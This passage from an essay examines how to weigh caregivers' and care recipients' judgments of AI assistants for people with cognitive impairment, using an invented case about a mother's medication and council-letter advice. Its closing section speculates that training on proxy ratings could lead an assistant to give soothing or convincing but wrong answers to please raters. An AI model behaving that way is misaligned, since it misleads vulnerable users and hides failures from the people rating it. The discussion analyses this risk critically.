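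Tanis and Lewis, cited by Meng and colleagues, apply the idea of "dignity of risk" to AI. They argue that people with cognitive disabilities should be able to make choices and accept reasonable risks instead of being shielded from all of them. The UN committee also defends a right to take risks and make mistakes. The argument is strongest when the possible harm is small and the restriction affects someone every day, as when a man needs a scan of another person's face to move a reminder by half an hour.

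The argument from dignity of risk is weaker when the person doesn't know about the risk. When the mother chose to ask the assistant about her tablet, she didn't knowingly accept the risk of getting advice from an assistant that hadn't asked which tablet it was. Dignity of risk gives her a claim to decide whether to use a fallible assistant, but it doesn't excuse the developer for leaving out that question.

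The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes a child's best interests a primary consideration. It also gives children who can form their own views the right to express them on matters that affect them. Adults must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. The Mental Capacity Act's powers generally don't cover children under 16, and the UN committee's objection to best interests applies only to adults.

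Suppose a father wants to remove a chatbot that his 13-year-old son uses for advice about friends. The son may know about benefits or harms that his father hasn't seen. In Martinez and colleagues' data, young people reported more symptoms than either caregivers or teachers did. On attention problems, they averaged 3.4 out of 12, against 2.2 from caregivers and 2.4 from teachers. The higher figure isn't necessarily the accurate one, but an adult who never asks won't know about the difference. A child's right to have his views given "due weight" still leaves the adult to decide how much they count, so the father can listen to his son and remove the chatbot anyway. A reviewer can at least ask him to write down what his son said and why he overruled it.

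All four standards require someone to ask the recipient. They differ most when the recipient gives a clear answer that seems dangerous, or when the recipient can't answer.

### A procedure for resolving a disagreement

These steps combine the research on disagreement with the legal standards. Nobody has tried them as a whole on AI help. If someone could be harmed during the review, the reviewer should deal with that danger first.

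1. **Check the facts.** Look at the card, the form and the conversation, and ring the pharmacist or the clinic. Records need care too. Medda and Gong (2026), in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, point out that a medication device with no record of a dose doesn't prove that the person missed it.

2. **Ask the recipient again.** Choose a better time of day, put the letter or the assistant's answer in front of them, and ask about one thing at a time. Do this without the caregiver in the room. The UN committee lists fear, aggression, threats, deception and manipulation as signs of undue influence, and an answer that changes when a relative walks in needs following up.

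3. **Find a third source.** This should be someone who sees a different part of the recipient's life and hasn't already discussed the matter with the caregiver. The third person shouldn't simply cast a deciding vote. If a nurse agrees with the daughter about the mother's evenings, that says nothing about her afternoons.

4. **Sort what remains by correctness, uptake and experience.** Send disputes about correctness to a qualified person or a reliable record. On uptake, prefer whoever saw the result, and check it if possible. On experience, the recipient's own consistent answer should normally stand. A dispute about what would be good for the recipient fits none of these and belongs with the decision about what to do.

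5. **Weigh the stakes.** Ask what would happen if the reviewer wrongly sided with the caregiver, and what would happen if they wrongly sided with the recipient. How bad would each mistake be, and could anyone put it right? Then look for the smallest change that deals with the serious risk.

6. **Record both answers.** Write down who gave each answer, when, and from which viewpoint, along with the decision, the reasons for it and a date to look at it again.

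*Systematic Review of Parent-Youth Discrepancies in Exposures to Community Violence* (2025) warns that averaging two people's ratings, or keeping only the more trusted one, can make a problem look larger or smaller than it is. If the mother gives the assistant 9 out of 10 and the daughter gives it 3, the average of 6 suggests that it was mediocre, when it comforted the mother but failed to get the form returned.

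Medda and Gong's design for AI in dementia care has a useful rule about complaints. The system logs each concern from a patient or caregiver with its source, and the concern can open a review but can't change anyone's permissions by itself. Under that rule, the daughter's complaint would get a prompt response without immediately locking her mother out. Medda and Gong tested the design on 18 scripted sequences of events and no patients, so they have shown that the software follows the rule but haven't shown that families benefit from it.

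### The lock on the mother's assistant

On Tuesday evening the daughter corrects the phone's calendar without waiting for the full procedure, because otherwise her mother might set off for the eye clinic on Wednesday morning. The reviewer then makes some calls, and on Wednesday talks to the mother at eleven o'clock, when she is usually at her best and her daughter is at work. The table shows the findings. These details, like the rest of the case, are invented.

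| Question | Mother | Daughter | What the check found | Which answer to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the tablet advice right? (correctness) | Yes | No | The late dose was harmless, but the assistant should have asked which tablet it was | The pharmacist's |
| Was the appointment day right? (correctness) | Yes | No | The clinic expects her on Thursday | The clinic's |
| Has she done what the letter asked? (uptake) | Yes, there was nothing to send | No | The form is still blank | The daughter's |
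| Did the explanation reassure her? (experience) | Yes | Only because she missed the point | She said the letter didn't worry her on Monday, and again on Wednesday | The mother's |

On the last question, the mother and daughter don't really contradict each other. The mother was reassured, and the daughter is explaining why. Her explanation may well be correct, and it is a reason to change how the assistant presents a deadline, but not to record that her mother was worried.

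The wrong day came from the phone's calendar, which the assistant had read out correctly. If the daughter had typed in the appointment herself a month earlier, a lock might not have prevented the wrong answer, because she could have approved her own mistake. Comparing the calendar with the clinic's card would do more good.

When the reviewer shows the mother the council's form, she is surprised and says she must have missed that part. Her reaction suggests that she hadn't taken in the instruction or had forgotten it, and it is some evidence that she isn't generally unaware of her difficulties. A neighbour who had tea with her at six on Monday remembers her being cheerful and saying the council business was sorted out. This supports both women's accounts, since the mother was calm and also believed there was nothing left to do.

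The reviewer then asks about the lock, one subject at a time. The mother doesn't mind someone else checking answers about pills, but she objects when it comes to letters, because she has always dealt with her own post. Fifteen minutes later, she gives the same answers to differently worded questions.

The stakes also differ by subject. The late tablet did no harm this time, but a late dose of another medicine could be dangerous, and the mistake might go unnoticed until it was too late. If the reviewer is wrong to restrict advice about medicines, the mother will have to make some extra calls to the pharmacist. A mistake about a letter usually leaves time to correct it, while a lock would take away help she values every time the post comes.

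So the assistant stops giving advice about doses and offers to ring the pharmacist. It still explains letters without anyone's approval, but it now puts any deadline at the top and, with the mother's permission, sends her daughter the date but not the letter's contents. The daughter helps with this form. Everyone reviews the arrangement in a month, and the record includes the daughter's view that the restrictions should have gone further.

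If the mother had refused any restriction on advice about pills, the standards could have led to different decisions. Under the Mental Capacity Act, her refusal would stand unless she couldn't understand the danger, in which case someone could restrict the advice in her best interests. The UN committee would have the reviewer look for her will and preferences whether or not she understood. If she had rung the pharmacist about every new medicine for forty years, that would be evidence that she wants reliable advice about pills, even though she dislikes the idea of a restriction.

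### Training an assistant on caregivers' approval

Developers often use people's ratings of an assistant's replies to train it as well as to assess it. Training makes the kinds of reply that score well more common, so if caregivers were the only raters, the assistant would learn to give the replies caregivers like. The rest of this discussion is inference from Meng and colleagues' interviews and the research on proxies, not from a training experiment.

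Meng and colleagues warn that the more a design suppresses a user's independent participation, the better it may look in evaluations that depend on caregivers. If an AI were trained on caregivers' ratings, this bias would also change how it behaves. In an invented example, recipients approve of 80 per cent of direct answers and 50 per cent of replies that tell them to ask a relative, while caregivers approve of 60 per cent of the direct answers and 85 per cent of the referrals. Training on the caregivers' ratings would favour referrals, although recipients much prefer direct answers.

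Combining the two groups' ratings into one score wouldn't remove the conflict. With the same figures, direct answers would score higher than referrals if caregivers' ratings had a weight below about 55 per cent, and lower if the weight were above that. Whoever set the weight would be deciding how much independence recipients keep, though they probably wouldn't describe it that way.

The assistant might not learn to refer everything to the family, because a daughter who gets six calls a day about the post may start giving referrals low ratings. It could instead learn to keep her mother from calling by giving soothing answers, which might be worse. Either way, the ratings would do little to improve anything that caregivers can't see. Parents often miss the emotional support in a child's conversations, so their ratings might not fall if the support disappeared. Wrong answers that sound convincing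 would also keep getting good ratings, because lay people accept most of them.

The assistant would still learn some useful things from caregivers' approval. The daughter objected to the tablet advice when her mother didn't, and enough objections like hers might train the assistant to ask which tablet someone means. It would be safer, though, to treat a caregiver's low rating as a reason to check the answer, and to train on the result of that check. Professionals would then rate correctness, uptake would be judged from later events, and recipients would rate their own experience, including those whose impairment is still mild enough for them to object.

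Training only on recipients' approval would create a different problem. The mother liked hearing that the letter was routine, and she would probably have rated that answer well whether or not it mentioned the form.
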